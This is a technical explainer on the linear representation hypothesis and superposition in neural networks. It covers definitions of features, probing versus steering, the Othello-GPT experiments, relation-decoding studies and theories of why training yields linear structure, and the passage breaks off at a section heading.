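# The linear representation hypothesis, and how superposition complicates reading features from neural networks

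## Features, activation vectors and what the hypothesis claims

A neural network is a function made of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies it by a table of learned weights, usually applies a simple nonlinear function, and outputs a new list. This new list is the layer's *activation vector* for that input. In a large language model, it has thousands of numbers for every token (a word or piece of a word), and people can seldom tell what any of them means by looking at them one by one. The linear representation hypothesis (LRH) is the claim that *features*, the properties of the input that a network represents, correspond to directions in the space of activation vectors. Under this hypothesis, an activation vector is a weighted sum of the directions of the features present.

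In 2013, before the hypothesis had its name, Mikolov and colleagues found that word embeddings (vectors, one per word, that a network learns from text) can be added and subtracted in a roughly meaningful way. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a vector near "queen". If this works in general, adding a single fixed vector leads approximately from any male word to its female counterpart. The name "linear representation hypothesis" caught on after Elhage, Hume and colleagues used it for neural networks in general in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Lee, Canby and colleagues counted the new papers on Google Scholar that contain the phrase and found 2 for 2022, 149 for 2024 and 447 for 2025. These papers do not all use the phrase to make the same claim.

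### Directions, dot products and neurons

If a layer produces d numbers, its activation vector is a point in d-dimensional space, or equivalently an arrow from the origin to that point. A direction is where an arrow points, regardless of its length. To measure how far an activation vector extends along a direction, we represent the direction by a vector of length 1 and take the *dot product* of the two, which means multiplying them entry by entry and adding the results. For example, (3, 4) extends 3 units along (1, 0), because 3 × 1 + 4 × 0 = 3. The dot product is zero when the two vectors are at right angles and negative when the angle between them is more than 90 degrees.

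Most of a neural network's computation consists of dot products. Each unit in the next layer takes the dot product of the incoming activations with its own weights, adds a constant (the bias), and applies a function such as the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. So if a dot product can extract information from a layer, the next layer can use that information in one step. Researchers also use dot products to extract information from outside the network, with a *linear probe*. They collect activation vectors for many inputs with known labels (French or not French, for example) and fit a vector whose dot product with the activations predicts the label.

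Whether the d coordinates are special among the directions one could examine depends on the architecture. Elhage and colleagues imagine applying an invertible linear transformation M to every word embedding and building its inverse into the weights that come next. The network computes the same function as before, but every coordinate now holds something different. The same is true of a transformer's residual stream, the running vector to which each layer adds its output. A ReLU breaks this symmetry because it acts on each coordinate separately, so a rotated network would no longer compute the same function. Coordinates that the architecture singles out in this way form a *privileged basis*. Elhage and colleagues reserve the word "neuron" for them, though many other writers call any coordinate a neuron.

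A privileged basis makes features more likely to line up with neurons but doesn't guarantee it. In InceptionV1, an image classifier, many early neurons respond to curves and apparently to nothing else. Another neuron in the same network responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Neurons that respond to several unrelated features are called *polysemantic*, and most neurons in language models seem to be of this kind.

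Most features are absent from most inputs. A paragraph of French tax law, for example, has nothing to do with dogs, chess or protein folding. Features are *sparse* if at most k of the m features are active on any one input, where k is much smaller than m.

### What counts as a feature

Features in vision models include curve detectors, dog-head detectors and neurons for particular famous people. In word embeddings, they include directions for male and female and for singular and plural. The term "feature" has proved hard to define, and Elhage and colleagues offer three candidate definitions without fully committing to any.

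The most permissive definition counts any function of the input as a feature. This is too broad because it doesn't distinguish "cat" and "car", which look like features, from "cat plus car", which looks like a mixture of two. It also doesn't account for the observation that the same features recur in separately trained models, which is what first got people interested.

Defining a feature as a property that humans understand fits the known examples, but it would exclude any property that a network uses and humans don't yet understand. Elhage and colleagues mention AlphaFold, the protein-structure model. If it relies on a chemical pattern that no chemist has described, that pattern should still count as a feature. Human concepts are also hard to divide into units. Smith (2024), in *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, asks whether "dog" is one simple concept or a compound of breeds,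 and whether "dog" and "greyhound" should both be on the list. A network may also compute things that aren't properties of the input. Smith's example is the counter in a program's loop, which has a clear function in the computation but corresponds to nothing in the input or output.

Elhage and colleagues had an odder definition in mind while writing, in which a feature is a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. This definition handles the AlphaFold case, and it naturally explains polysemantic neurons as the result of a network being too small. They concede that it is slightly circular. Smith goes further, arguing that the definition only makes sense if a large enough network would give each such property its own explicit representation, which is a good part of what the hypothesis is supposed to establish.

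Mathematical work can sidestep the dispute. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) define a feature as any function z_i that assigns a number to each text, such as 1 if the text is a question and 0 if not. The value depends only on the text, so features exist whether or not any model represents them. This is the permissive definition, and it works for them because they fix a list of m features and ask what storing it would require, without asking which features are real.

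### Decomposability and linearity

Elhage and colleagues split the hypothesis into two properties. One is *decomposability*, which means that one can describe a representation in terms of features that each make sense independently of the others. For example, thirty yes-or-no features in a layer have about a billion possible combinations. If each feature's meaning is the same regardless of the others, a researcher has only thirty meanings to learn. If every feature's meaning depended on the others, so that the pattern for "French" meant French in questions but German in statements, the researcher might have to learn each of the billion combinations separately.

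*Linearity* adds that each feature i has a fixed representation vector a_i, and that features combine by addition. When the features take values z_1, ..., z_m, the activation vector is

f = z_1 a_1 + z_2 a_2 + ... + z_m a_m,

or f = Az for short, where the columns of the matrix A are the representation vectors. Wattenberg and Viégas, in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024), state the whole hypothesis in this form, as a weighted sum of feature vectors.

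The hypothesis requires only the last step, from a feature's value to the activation vector, to be linear. The feature itself can be a nonlinear function of the input. Whether a text is sarcastic, for example, depends nonlinearly on its words, and a network may need many layers to work it out. Finding a direction for a feature therefore does not show how the network computed it. In Smith's example, a direction for Arabic text might reflect a simple check for letters of the Arabic alphabet or something sensitive to grammar.

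Elhage and colleagues give three reasons to expect networks to represent features linearly. First, a unit that matches its input against a template outputs a larger number for a better match, and that number multiplies a fixed vector, as in a linear representation. Second, if a feature has a direction, every unit in the next layer can read it with one dot product, whereas a nonlinear code would take extra layers to decode. Third, separate directions for separate features let a network apply what it has learned about one feature to new combinations of features. These reasons make linear codes likely but don't rule out others. Elhage and colleagues construct a nonlinear representation that a network with several layers can read, though their intuition is that such codes are inefficient.

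Two further properties complete a ladder, each rung stricter than the one before:

1. **Decomposable.** The activations break down into features whose meaning does not depend on the values of other features.
2. **Linear.** Each feature has a direction, and f = Az.
3. **Not in superposition.** The matrix A^T A, which lists the dot products between all pairs of representation vectors, is invertible. This holds exactly when no representation vector is a weighted sum of the others.
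4. **Basis-aligned.** Each representation vector has a single nonzero entry, so that each feature has a neuron to itself. (If each vector has only a few nonzero entries, the alignment is partial.) This rung requires a privileged basis.

Elhage and colleagues expect decomposability and linearity to be widespread, but expect freedom from superposition and alignment with neurons only sometimes. If a network linearly stores m features in d dimensions and m > d, the representation vectors cannot all be linearly independent, so the features are in superposition.

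People often confuse polysemanticity with superposition, because superposition is the usual explanation for polysemantic neurons. If there are more features than neurons, some neuron must serve several features. But a neuron can also serve several features when there are no more features than neurons, and the LessWrong post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* argues for keeping the two terms separate. For example, two neurons might represent two features with the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1). Both neurons respond to both features because the vectors sit at 45 degrees to the neuron axes. The features are not in superposition, since there are as many dimensions as features and the vectors are at right angles to each other.

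Even the most basic claim, decomposability, has no agreed wording. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes it as a split into *linearly independent* features. Taken literally, this rules out superposition, which Elhage and colleagues did not intend to exclude.

### Storing a feature linearly and reading it linearly

Garg and colleagues observe that the literature has often treated two claims about features as equivalent, and they define them separately. *Linear representation* is the claim that f = Az, which describes how features get into the activations. *Linear accessibility* concerns how to get them out. It is the claim that for each feature there is a probe vector b_i whose dot product with f is within some tolerance ε of the true value z_i, for every input in a stated set. If the probe vectors are the columns of a matrix B, every entry of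 B^T f is within ε of the matching entry of z.

A small case shows what each claim asserts. Let three features record whether a text is in French, whether it is a question, and whether it is about dogs. Store them in three dimensions with these vectors:

| Feature | Representation vector | Probe vector |
|---|---|---|
| French | (1, 0, 0) | (1, −1, 0) |
| Question | (1, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| Dogs | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) |

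A French question about something other than dogs has z = (1, 1, 0). Under linear representation, its activation vector is the sum of the first two representation vectors, (2, 1, 0). Linear accessibility is the claim that suitable probes exist. Here the three probes give dot products of 1, 1 and 0, which match z. They work because each probe is at right angles to the other features' representation vectors, even though the French and question representation vectors are not at right angles to each other. Using the French representation vector as its own probe would have given 2 instead of 1, because the question feature also contributes to the dot product.

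The same three features can also be stored in two dimensions, using representation vectors of length 1 spaced 120 degrees apart. Linear representation still holds, since the activations are still sums of fixed vectors, but exact linear access is now impossible. The three representation vectors add up to zero, so any one probe's responses to them must also add up to zero. The correct responses for the French probe are 1, 0 and 0, which add up to 1. Its three errors therefore add up to −1, so at least one of them must be 1/3 or more in size. Each probe keeps its largest error to 1/3 if it points along its own feature's vector and has length 2/3. A French text that is neither a question nor about dogs then gives readings of 2/3, −1/3 and −1/3.

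A nonlinear rule that picks the largest of the three readings does better, and always identifies the active feature if exactly one is active. So the information is present and stored linearly, but a dot product cannot retrieve it cleanly. The condition that only one feature is active matters. A French question about dogs has the activation vector (0, 0), the same as a text with none of the three features, so no method can tell the two texts apart from their activation vectors.

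Features can also be linearly accessible without being linearly represented. Suppose a layer outputs (z_1, z_2, z_1 z_2), where z_1 and z_2 are the values of the French and question features. Linear probes can read both values exactly from the first two coordinates, but no sum of two fixed vectors scaled by z_1 and z_2 can produce the third. The representation becomes linear again if "French question" counts as a feature in its own right. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that whether a representation is linear depends on what one takes the features to be.

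Steering, in which researchers add a vector to the activations to change what a model does, relies on linear representation, while probing relies on linear accessibility. Sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to rewrite activations as sparse sums of many directions, rely on both because they encode and decode linearly. Evidence that one tool works therefore does not necessarily support the assumption behind another. Garg and colleagues prove that making features accessible by dot product takes more dimensions than only storing them.

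### How much the hypothesis covers

The claim that networks represent features as directions doesn't specify how many features it covers. Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind writing in a personal capacity, distinguished a *weak* LRH, that some or many of the features networks use have linear directions, from a *strong* LRH, that all or the vast majority do. He considered the weak form well supported and the strong form speculative, because confirming that some features have linear directions, however many, doesn't show what else the network is doing.

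The difference matters in practice. One proposal for making AI systems safe is to list every feature in a model and check whether any is dangerous. This requires both the strong form and what Smith calls the monosemanticity assumption, that each direction has a single meaning which a person can understand in isolation. Neither assumption implies the other. A network might compute only with linear directions that no human could interpret, or it might use interpretable concepts in a format more complicated than a direction. Smith later thought his post had been too cautious and that "is wrong" would have been a better title than "could be wrong". He also conceded that his statement of the weak form went further than the evidence he had in mind, which was that researchers can often find uncontroversial examples of linear directions. Lee and colleagues see a deeper problem with the weak form,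 which is that hardly any result could refute it.

### What it means for one concept to have a direction

Park, Choe and Veitch took up a question that the strong and weak forms leave alone. Their starting point is the counterfactual pair: two words that differ in one concept and otherwise match, such as "king" and "queen". From such pairs they derive three senses in which a concept can be linear, which Lee and colleagues summarise as follows:

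- **Subspace.** All the pairs for the concept share one subspace.
- **Measurement.** A linear probe can measure the concept.
- **Intervention.** Adding a steering vector can change the concept.

*A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) describes an earlier version of the subspace sense, which it calls the linear subspace hypothesis and traces to Bolukbasi and colleagues in 2016. The earlier version is stricter in one respect, because it holds that the subspace contains *all* the information about a concept such as grammatical number, so deleting the subspace should delete the concept. Jiang and colleagues, in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024), adapt the Park definition to a single direction. They require the difference vectors for a concept to be positive multiples of one unit vector, so only their lengths can vary from pair to pair.

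A language model scores each candidate next word by taking the dot product of a vector for the context with a vector for the word. In the Park framework, as described in *From Weights to Activations* (2026), measurement (probing) corresponds to directions in the space of word vectors, and intervention (steering) to directions in the space of context vectors. The version of the definition in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) also requires that moving the context vector along the direction for one attribute leave the probability of another attribute unchanged. For example, a steering vector for French would not meet this requirement if it also made the text ruder.

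Park, Choe and Veitch show that the three senses coincide under a suitable choice of inner product (a generalised dot product). The result is elegant, but Lee and colleagues point out that its scope is narrow. The theory formally covers only the last layer, just before the model scores words, while most probing and steering takes place in the middle layers. Many features also have no counterfactual pairs. For example, Anthropic researchers found a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of the company's Claude models, but the bridge has no obvious opposite.

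### Linear need not mean one-dimensional

Chris Olah, who co-wrote *Toy Models of Superposition*, came to think that its definition had conflated two claims. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), he separates the claim that features are one-dimensional from the claim that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense. The second claim requires that features combine by addition and that a feature's contribution to the activations scales with its intensity, so doubling the intensity doubles the contribution's length without changing its direction.

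A feature that occupies a plane can satisfy both requirements. Olah pictures a set of points, each standing for a particular meaning, with a ray from the origin through each one. Moving along a ray changes intensity, and moving from one ray to another changes meaning. He considers mathematical linearity much more important than the claim that features are one-dimensional. Most existing methods would need little change if some features took up several dimensions, but if features did not add and scale, researchers would have to return to basic questions such as how to interpret a network's weights. He also considers a possible third requirement, that a linear function can read off a feature's intensity up to some noise, but is unsure whether it belongs in the definition. This requirement is close to what Garg and colleagues later defined as linear accessibility.

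### A family of hypotheses

Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that all these versions of the LRH lack a rule for when two sets of activations count as the same representation. The rule is needed because a claim about a representation should hold however the representation is written down. In mathematics, such a rule is expressed as a *group* of transformations, here the changes of coordinates that are treated as leaving the representation unchanged. Different versions of the LRH fit different rules, and Yao and colleagues conclude that the LRH is a family of hypotheses.

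Steering vectors and probes transform differently under a change of coordinates, although both are lists of d numbers and researchers often treat them as interchangeable. For example, in two dimensions, a steering vector and a probe might both be (1, 1). If the first coordinate of every activation is doubled, the steering vector becomes (2, 1), because it is a displacement between activations. The probe becomes (1/2, 1), because it has to give the same readings on the rescaled activations, so the two no longer point the same way. In general, if M is the change of coordinates, displacements transform by M and probes by its inverse transpose. Saying that a probe and a steering vector share "the same direction" therefore requires a definition of angle, which none of the common formulations of the hypothesis supplies.

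Yao and colleagues sort the formulations by what kind of object they take a feature to be: a displacement, a decoder, a term in a sum, or a subspace. They also rank the properties that people report by how wide a range of coordinate changes preserves them. Any invertible linear change of coordinates preserves whether several points lie on one line. Rotation and uniform rescaling preserve angles and cosine similarities, but uneven stretching does not. Lengths change even under uniform rescaling. A single study can rely on properties from more than one of these levels. For example, Arditi and colleagues extracted one vector connected with a chat model's refusals. They added it to the activations, where its length matters, and also projected it out, where only the line it spans matters. Both interventions worked. Yao and colleagues accept both but object to reporting them as evidence for a single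 object.

This limits how far a result in one formulation supports another, but it isn't evidence against linear features. In places, the limit comes from the network's own architecture. A transformer's attention mechanism, for example, compares "query" vectors with "key" vectors by dot product. As in the thought experiment with M and its inverse, one can transform all the queries by any invertible matrix and cancel the effect in the keys. The model's behaviour stays exactly the same, but the angles between query directions can change. A cosine similarity between queries therefore depends on an arbitrary choice among many sets of weights that compute the same function. This transformation doesn't affect the residual stream, so it gives no reason to discard angles measured there.

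## What tests on trained networks have found

The weak form of the hypothesis, that some features have linear directions, is hard to refute because its defenders can say that any counterexample isn't one of those features. Lee and colleagues propose making claims about one feature at a time. They define a testable claim as one that specifies a model, a place in that model (usually a layer), a feature, a dataset, a way to score errors, and a tolerance ε. The feature passes if some matrix W and offset b can predict it from the activation vector f, as Wf + b, with an average error of at most ε over the dataset.

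For a feature with a few possible values, a linear probe can be scored 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, so its average error is 1 minus its accuracy. One could then claim, for example, that a linear probe on layer 15 of a named model separates French from other languages in Wikipedia sentences with at least 99% accuracy. Anyone with the model can test whether this is true. Lee and colleagues call a feature that passes such a test "linearly represented", but their definition concerns reading a feature out, so it is a form of linear accessibility. It is looser than the version of Garg and colleagues, who require an error within ε on every input, because a probe with a low average error can still fail badly on rare inputs.

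Some researchers run significance tests instead. Guo and colleagues, for example, measured how well embeddings line up with attributes such as gender, age and occupation, and compared this with the result after randomly shuffling the attributes. Lee and colleagues object that such a test can only reject one particular assumption about how embeddings would look without linear structure, which isn't enough to establish the linear representation hypothesis.

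### Decodable features and used features

Lee and colleagues also ask researchers to say whether they are claiming that a feature is *decodable*, meaning that a linear probe can read it from the activations, or that the model *uses* the feature, meaning that later layers depend on this representation to produce the output.

A probe can only support the first claim. The researcher trains it separately from the network, using labels that the network is not given, so its accuracy doesn't show whether the network uses the information. Activation vectors carry a good deal of information as a by-product. For example, a probe might read sentence length from the activations of a network that identifies languages, even if nothing in the later layers depends on length.

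A flexible enough probe may also learn the task itself instead of reading the answer from the network. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang addressed this with control tasks, in which the same kind of probe has to learn arbitrary labels. If it does nearly as well on those, its accuracy on the real labels is weak evidence about the network. Restricting probes to linear functions reduces this problem, but a linear probe can miss information that is there. White and colleagues recovered the grammatical structure of sentences in several languages more accurately with a nonlinear probe than with comparable linear ones.

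To test whether a model uses a feature that a probe has found, researchers change the activations so that the feature appears to have a different value, then check whether the output changes as it should. If moving the activations along the "French" direction makes the model continue an English text in French, later layers respond to that direction. If the output stays the same, the model may not use what the probe found.

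### Word analogies

The oldest test of linear structure uses questions of the form "a is to b as c is to what?" The researcher computes b − a + c from the words' embeddings and picks the word whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the result (the dot product after scaling both vectors to length 1). GloVe, a set of word embeddings from 2014, reportedly answered 75% of such questions correctly. In 2016, Gladkova and colleagues introduced BATS, a larger test with 99,200 questions in 40 categories. Lee and colleagues report that GloVe's accuracy on BATS was below 30%.

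Most relations in the wider set did not show the regularity that the high score on the narrow set had suggested. A relation that fails the analogy test can still be recovered from the embeddings by a method that learns from examples, because the test checks only whether one fixed offset leads from every first word to its partner.

### The Othello experiments

Language has no agreed list of features, which makes it hard to know what to probe for. Board games avoid this problem because the researcher knows the state of the board after every move. In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board, and each move flips any opposing discs it encloses in a line. For *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li and colleagues trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on lists of moves, such as "A4", without giving it the board or the rules, and had it predict which moves were legal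 next.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each tile as black, white or empty. Nonlinear probes had an error rate of 1.7% on the trained network and 26.2% on an untrained one, according to the summary in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025). Linear probes did poorly. These results suggested that the network tracked the board but stored it nonlinearly.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same network using the labels "mine" and "yours", relative to the player whose turn it was, instead of "black" and "white". The table gives the percentage of tiles that each method classified correctly at layer 0, the first layer they measured, and at layer 4.

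| Method | Labels | Layer 0 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Black, white, empty | 62.2 | 75.0 |
| Nonlinear probe | Black, white, empty | 63.4 | 97.5 |
| Linear probe | Mine, yours, empty | 90.9 | 99.0 |

Always guessing the most common state of each tile at each point in the game gives 61.8%.

The labels matter so much because a linear probe can compute weighted sums of variables but not their product. Let s be +1 if a disc is mine (it belongs to the player about to move) and −1 if it is yours, and let t be +1 if black is to move and −1 if white is. The disc is black when s and t are equal, so its colour is the product st. If the network stores s and t along separate directions, a linear probe can't recover the colour from them. It can still find the empty tiles. About 46% of tiles are empty on average over a 60-move game, so a probe that identified every empty tile and guessed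 the colour of the rest would score about 73%, close to the 75% that the linear colour probe reached.

A failed linear probe may mean only that the researcher chose the wrong feature. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a network that computes the gravitational force between two objects and has a neuron whose activation is the square of the distance between them. One could call this a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance, the quantity in Newton's law. They conclude that what counts as a natural feature may depend on the observer.

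The linear representation hypothesis is weaker if researchers can keep redefining a feature until a linear probe works. In the Othello case, the new labels had other support from the network's attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the sequence, and stronger support from interventions. Some heads attended only to the current player's moves, and others only to the opponent's.

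To test interventions on a network trained on Othello, Nanda and colleagues built 1,000 cases, each a partial game plus a target board that differed from the real one in one tile. To turn one of "your" discs into "mine", they added a multiple of the probe's "mine" direction to the residual stream at every layer. They then compared the network's top N predictions with the N legal moves on the target board, counting both the wrong moves it included and the legal moves it left out. The network averaged 2.72 errors per case without intervention and 0.10 with the added vector. The earlier method of Li and colleagues, which used a nonlinear probe to adjust activations repeatedly, gave 0.12. When the intervention erased a disc instead, errors fell from 2.73 to 0.02.

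So the directions carry information that the network uses, at least when interventions cover enough layers. Interventions on too few layers did not reliably change the predictions, perhaps because information from earlier layers remains in the residual stream or because later layers undo the change. The board directions don't explain everything the network does. From about the middle of the game, it often computed the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the first one where probes could read the whole board. Nanda and colleagues suspect that simpler rules suffice when few tiles are empty. Interventions still worked in these late positions, with 0.11 errors compared with 1.99 without intervention.

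In smaller versions of the network, linear probes can decode the board state even when the model does not use it. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), a one-layer Othello model with a single attention head played legal moves about 95% of the time. Linear probes on its first layer did about as well as probes on the first layer of models with four or eight layers, but changing the represented board state in one-layer models had no corresponding effect on the next move. A four-layer model with one head did use the board state, with results similar to those of the eight-layer model.

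### Facts that appear often in training

Othello-GPT stores its board state linearly. Large language models store some relations linearly, but apparently not all. Hernandez and colleagues found a good linear approximation for over 80% of the entities in the relation between a country and its largest city, but for fewer than 30% in the relation between a star and its constellation. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) later looked for the reason in the training data, in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*.

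"Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models" tested a type of linearity that involves a matrix instead of a single direction. For example, a model completes the prompt "Miles Davis plays the" with "trumpet". Let s be the activation vector for "Miles Davis" at a middle layer, and o the activation vector at the last layer from which the model predicts "trumpet". Many nonlinear layers lie between the two, and the researchers tested whether one matrix W and one offset b still give o ≈ Ws + b for every musician and instrument. To find W, they computed how small changes in s change o for eight examples of the relation, averaged the results, and multiplied the average by a scaling factor specific to the relation.

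Merullo and colleagues scored each relation mainly by *causality*, which tests whether the model uses the representation. They used W to edit one subject's vector so that the model should give another subject's answer (such as "guitar" for Miles Davis), and recorded how often it did. They tested 24 factual relations in GPT-J and two sizes of OLMo, all of which have public training data. For OLMo, they also used eight checkpoints saved during training, so they could count how often each subject and object had appeared together by each checkpoint.

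Causality correlated strongly with these co-occurrence counts (r = 0.82), more strongly than with how often the subject or the object appeared alone. It consistently exceeded 0.9, which Merullo and colleagues treat as nearly perfect linearity, once the pairs in a relation had co-occurred on average about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for OLMo-1B. It made little difference whether a model reached its threshold early or late in training. The larger models needed fewer co-occurrences, but three models are too few to establish a rule about size.

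A model can recall facts without storing them linearly. With a few examples in the prompt, OLMo-7B named the right constellation for a star 84% of the time, but the causality score for this relation was only 44%. A star and its constellation appeared together about 21 times on average in the whole training set. How the model recalls these facts is unknown. Linear structure can also form while accuracy is still low. At one point in training, the relation between foods and countries had a causality score of 65% when the model's accuracy was 42%.

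Merullo and colleagues also tested the link between frequency and linearity by training a regression to estimate from the linearity scores how often an object appeared in the training data. Fitted on OLMo and applied to GPT-J, the regression came within a factor of ten of the true count 65% of the time, compared with 42% for one based on the model's output probabilities and accuracy. All this evidence is correlational. Merullo and colleagues did not vary how often a pair appeared and retrain the model, and frequent facts may differ from rare ones in other ways. "Linear" is also used narrowly here, since a rare relation that fails the test has no single good W, but its subjects and objects may still have their own directions.

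### Probes on new data

The definition needs to include a dataset because a probe can be accurate on the examples it was trained on and fail on others. In a well-known case, Azaria and Mitchell trained classifiers on a language model's activations to predict whether statements were true. Levinstein and Herrmann later showed that such probes failed to generalise even to negated statements, as *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts. A probe trained on sentences like "Paris is in France" might learn to detect whether two names are associated, and would then also rate "Paris is not in France" as true. Marks and Tegmark suggested that these probes pick up features that merely correlate with truth in the training data.

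Probes on newer models can still fail on inputs that differ from their training data. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) trained probes on Qwen models to predict language learners' proficiency from their writing. Performance dropped by 37.9% on collections of texts from outside the training data. The probes seemed to rely on the language and topic of a text, which happened to correlate with proficiency scores. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) found that probes on Google's Gemini models performed poorly when inputs shifted to long contexts and multi-turn conversations.

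Some probes transfer well. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) trained probes to separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences and tested them on other grammatical phenomena. Excluding cases where a probe was trained and tested on the same phenomenon lowered the share of successful probes by only 2% to 4% on average. The probes were still more accurate on the phenomenon they were trained on, by an average of 14.0% at the critical region of the sentence and 6.6% at the final region. These results are consistent with a general direction for grammaticality, with each probe also picking up something specific to its training phenomenon.

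A probe may transfer poorly for at least two reasons, and accuracy alone isn't enough to distinguish them. The feature may have a consistent direction that the probe missed because a correlated feature skewed it, in which case the hypothesis can still hold. Or the feature may have a different direction in each setting, in which case the hypothesis is false for that feature over the combined dataset.

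A signal that is linear in one kind of task may not be linear in another. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) compares linear and nonlinear probes that predict, before a model writes its answer, whether the answer will be correct. It scores them by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure, so 0.5 is chance. Under ordinary decoding, nonlinear probes had little or no advantage. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with high reasoning effort, the linear probe scored 0.64 and the nonlinear one 0.76. Both types did about equally well at predicting how difficult humans would find a question. The reasoning mode may have changed how the model encodes information about success, so that a linear probe can read only part of it.

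### Why training might produce linear structure

The simplest explanation for why networks store features linearly is that the next layer can read them in one step. Nanda and colleagues offer this as a possible reason for the Othello result, but Lee and colleagues regard explanations based on easy retrieval as largely speculative. Such explanations give a reason why linear codes would benefit a network, but they don't show that training finds them.

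*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang et al.) tries to prove that language models learn to represent concepts linearly. It uses a simplified picture of language in which a list of yes-or-no concepts determines each next word, and a context fixes some of these concepts and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royalty but leaves gender open, so either "king" or "queen" can follow. The model gives each context a vector u and each word a vector w, and the probability of a word is proportional to exp(u · w). For gender, the goal is to show that w_queen − w_king is parallel to w_woman − w_man, and likewise for every other pair that differs only in gender.

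The first argument uses log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities:

1. In any context u, the log-odds of "queen" over "king" equal u · (w_queen − w_king), because the rest of the probability formula cancels.
2. Assume that gender has the same log-odds in every context that leaves it open, whatever the other concepts are, and that the model has learned this. Then u · (w_queen − w_king) and u · (w_woman − w_man) are the same number for all those contexts.
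3. Subtracting one from the other, the difference between the two difference vectors has a dot product of zero with every such u. Within the space that these context vectors span, the two difference vectors are therefore identical.

The second step makes a strong assumption, which holds if the concepts are statistically independent but can fail in real text. A sentence about a nurse and a sentence about an admiral can both leave gender open while making very different pronouns likely. The argument also doesn't cover directions that appear only in contexts where gender is already fixed.

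A second argument, based on how the model learns, covers those directions. Suppose one context, with vector u_female, establishes that the person is female, and another, with vector u_male, that the person is male. In the first, the model should make "queen" overwhelmingly more likely than "king", so the dot product of u_female with the difference between the word vectors, w_queen − w_king, has to grow without limit. In the second, the dot product with u_male has to fall without limit. If the context vectors stay fixed, finding the difference vector is a small classification problem with an exponential loss. Earlier work had shown that, on such problems, gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts weights in the direction that reduces the loss fastest, converges on the direction that separates the two cases with the widest margin. This direction depends only on the context vectors, which are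 the same for every male–female word pair. The difference vectors of all these pairs therefore converge on the same direction, and the cosine similarity between any two of them approaches 1.

The proof covers one part of training and assumes that the context vectors stay fixed and that training continues forever. In a real model, the context vectors change along with the word vectors. Jiang and colleagues present the result as a sign of what the learning process tends to produce. Their simulations produced linear structure even when they chose the relations between concepts at random, which suggests that the first argument's assumption is not essential.

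### How alignment changes during training

Trained networks seldom reach the perfect alignment that the gradient descent argument predicts. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, trained a convolutional network on images of coloured shapes and found that alignment rose, then fell and levelled off well below 1. They then worked out how alignment changes throughout training in a simpler network.

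Suppose the inputs have a shape (s = +1 for squares, −1 for circles) and a colour (c = +1 for red, −1 for blue). The average activation vector for each combination can be written exactly as

g_0 + s g_S + c g_C + sc g_SC,

where the last term depends on shape and colour jointly. Among red inputs, moving from circle to square adds 2(g_S + g_SC). Among blue inputs, it adds 2(g_S − g_SC). The cosine similarity between these two shape directions is what Yang and colleagues call *abstraction*, α. If g_S and g_SC are at right angles, it works out as

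α = (1 − ν)/(1 + ν), where ν = |g_SC|²/|g_S|².

Without a joint term, ν is 0 and α is 1, so "square" has the same direction whatever the colour. If the joint term is as large as the shape term, the two directions are at right angles.

A probe trained in one setting can fail in another because the feature's direction changes. The alignment between the two directions, α, predicts how well the probe transfers. For example, a probe might be trained to recognise squares among red inputs and then used on blue ones. If the blue readings are roughly normally distributed, the error rate is about Φ(−rα), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and r is the distance between the blue squares and circles relative to their spread. With r = 2, the error is 2% at α = 1, 16% at α = 0.5 and 50%, no better than chance, at α = 0.

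For a network with one hidden layer and no nonlinear functions, Yang and colleagues derive the final value of α. Let ν_x be the ratio ν for the raw inputs and ν_y the ratio for the outputs that the network learns to produce. Then

α_final = (1 − √(ν_x ν_y))/(1 + √(ν_x ν_y)).

If ν_x = 1 and ν_y = 1/4, the final alignment is 1/3. It is perfect if either ratio is zero, for example when the network has to output shape and colour as separate labels. In next-word prediction, alignment may not be perfect, because the target words can depend on several concepts jointly. In the typical case where shape dominates the joint term overall, alignment rises above its final value before settling. With very small initial weights, it comes close to 1 and can stay there so long that it looks permanent.

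Yang and colleagues prove that, in very wide networks with one hidden layer, applying a ReLU or an S-shaped nonlinear function never increases the size of α and generally reduces it. They tested this on Gemma 4 E2B, a small open language model from Google, using 18 translation concepts such as English to Spanish, each with 80 word pairs. When they removed the nonlinear function from the block just before the layer they measured, alignment rose for all 18 concepts, and probes transferred at least as well for 17 of them. Probe accuracy rose by only about one percentage point on average. The exact solutions rest on strong symmetry assumptions, and the theory does not yet extend to deep nonlinear networks, which include every large language model.

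### The theory and the evidence concern different layers

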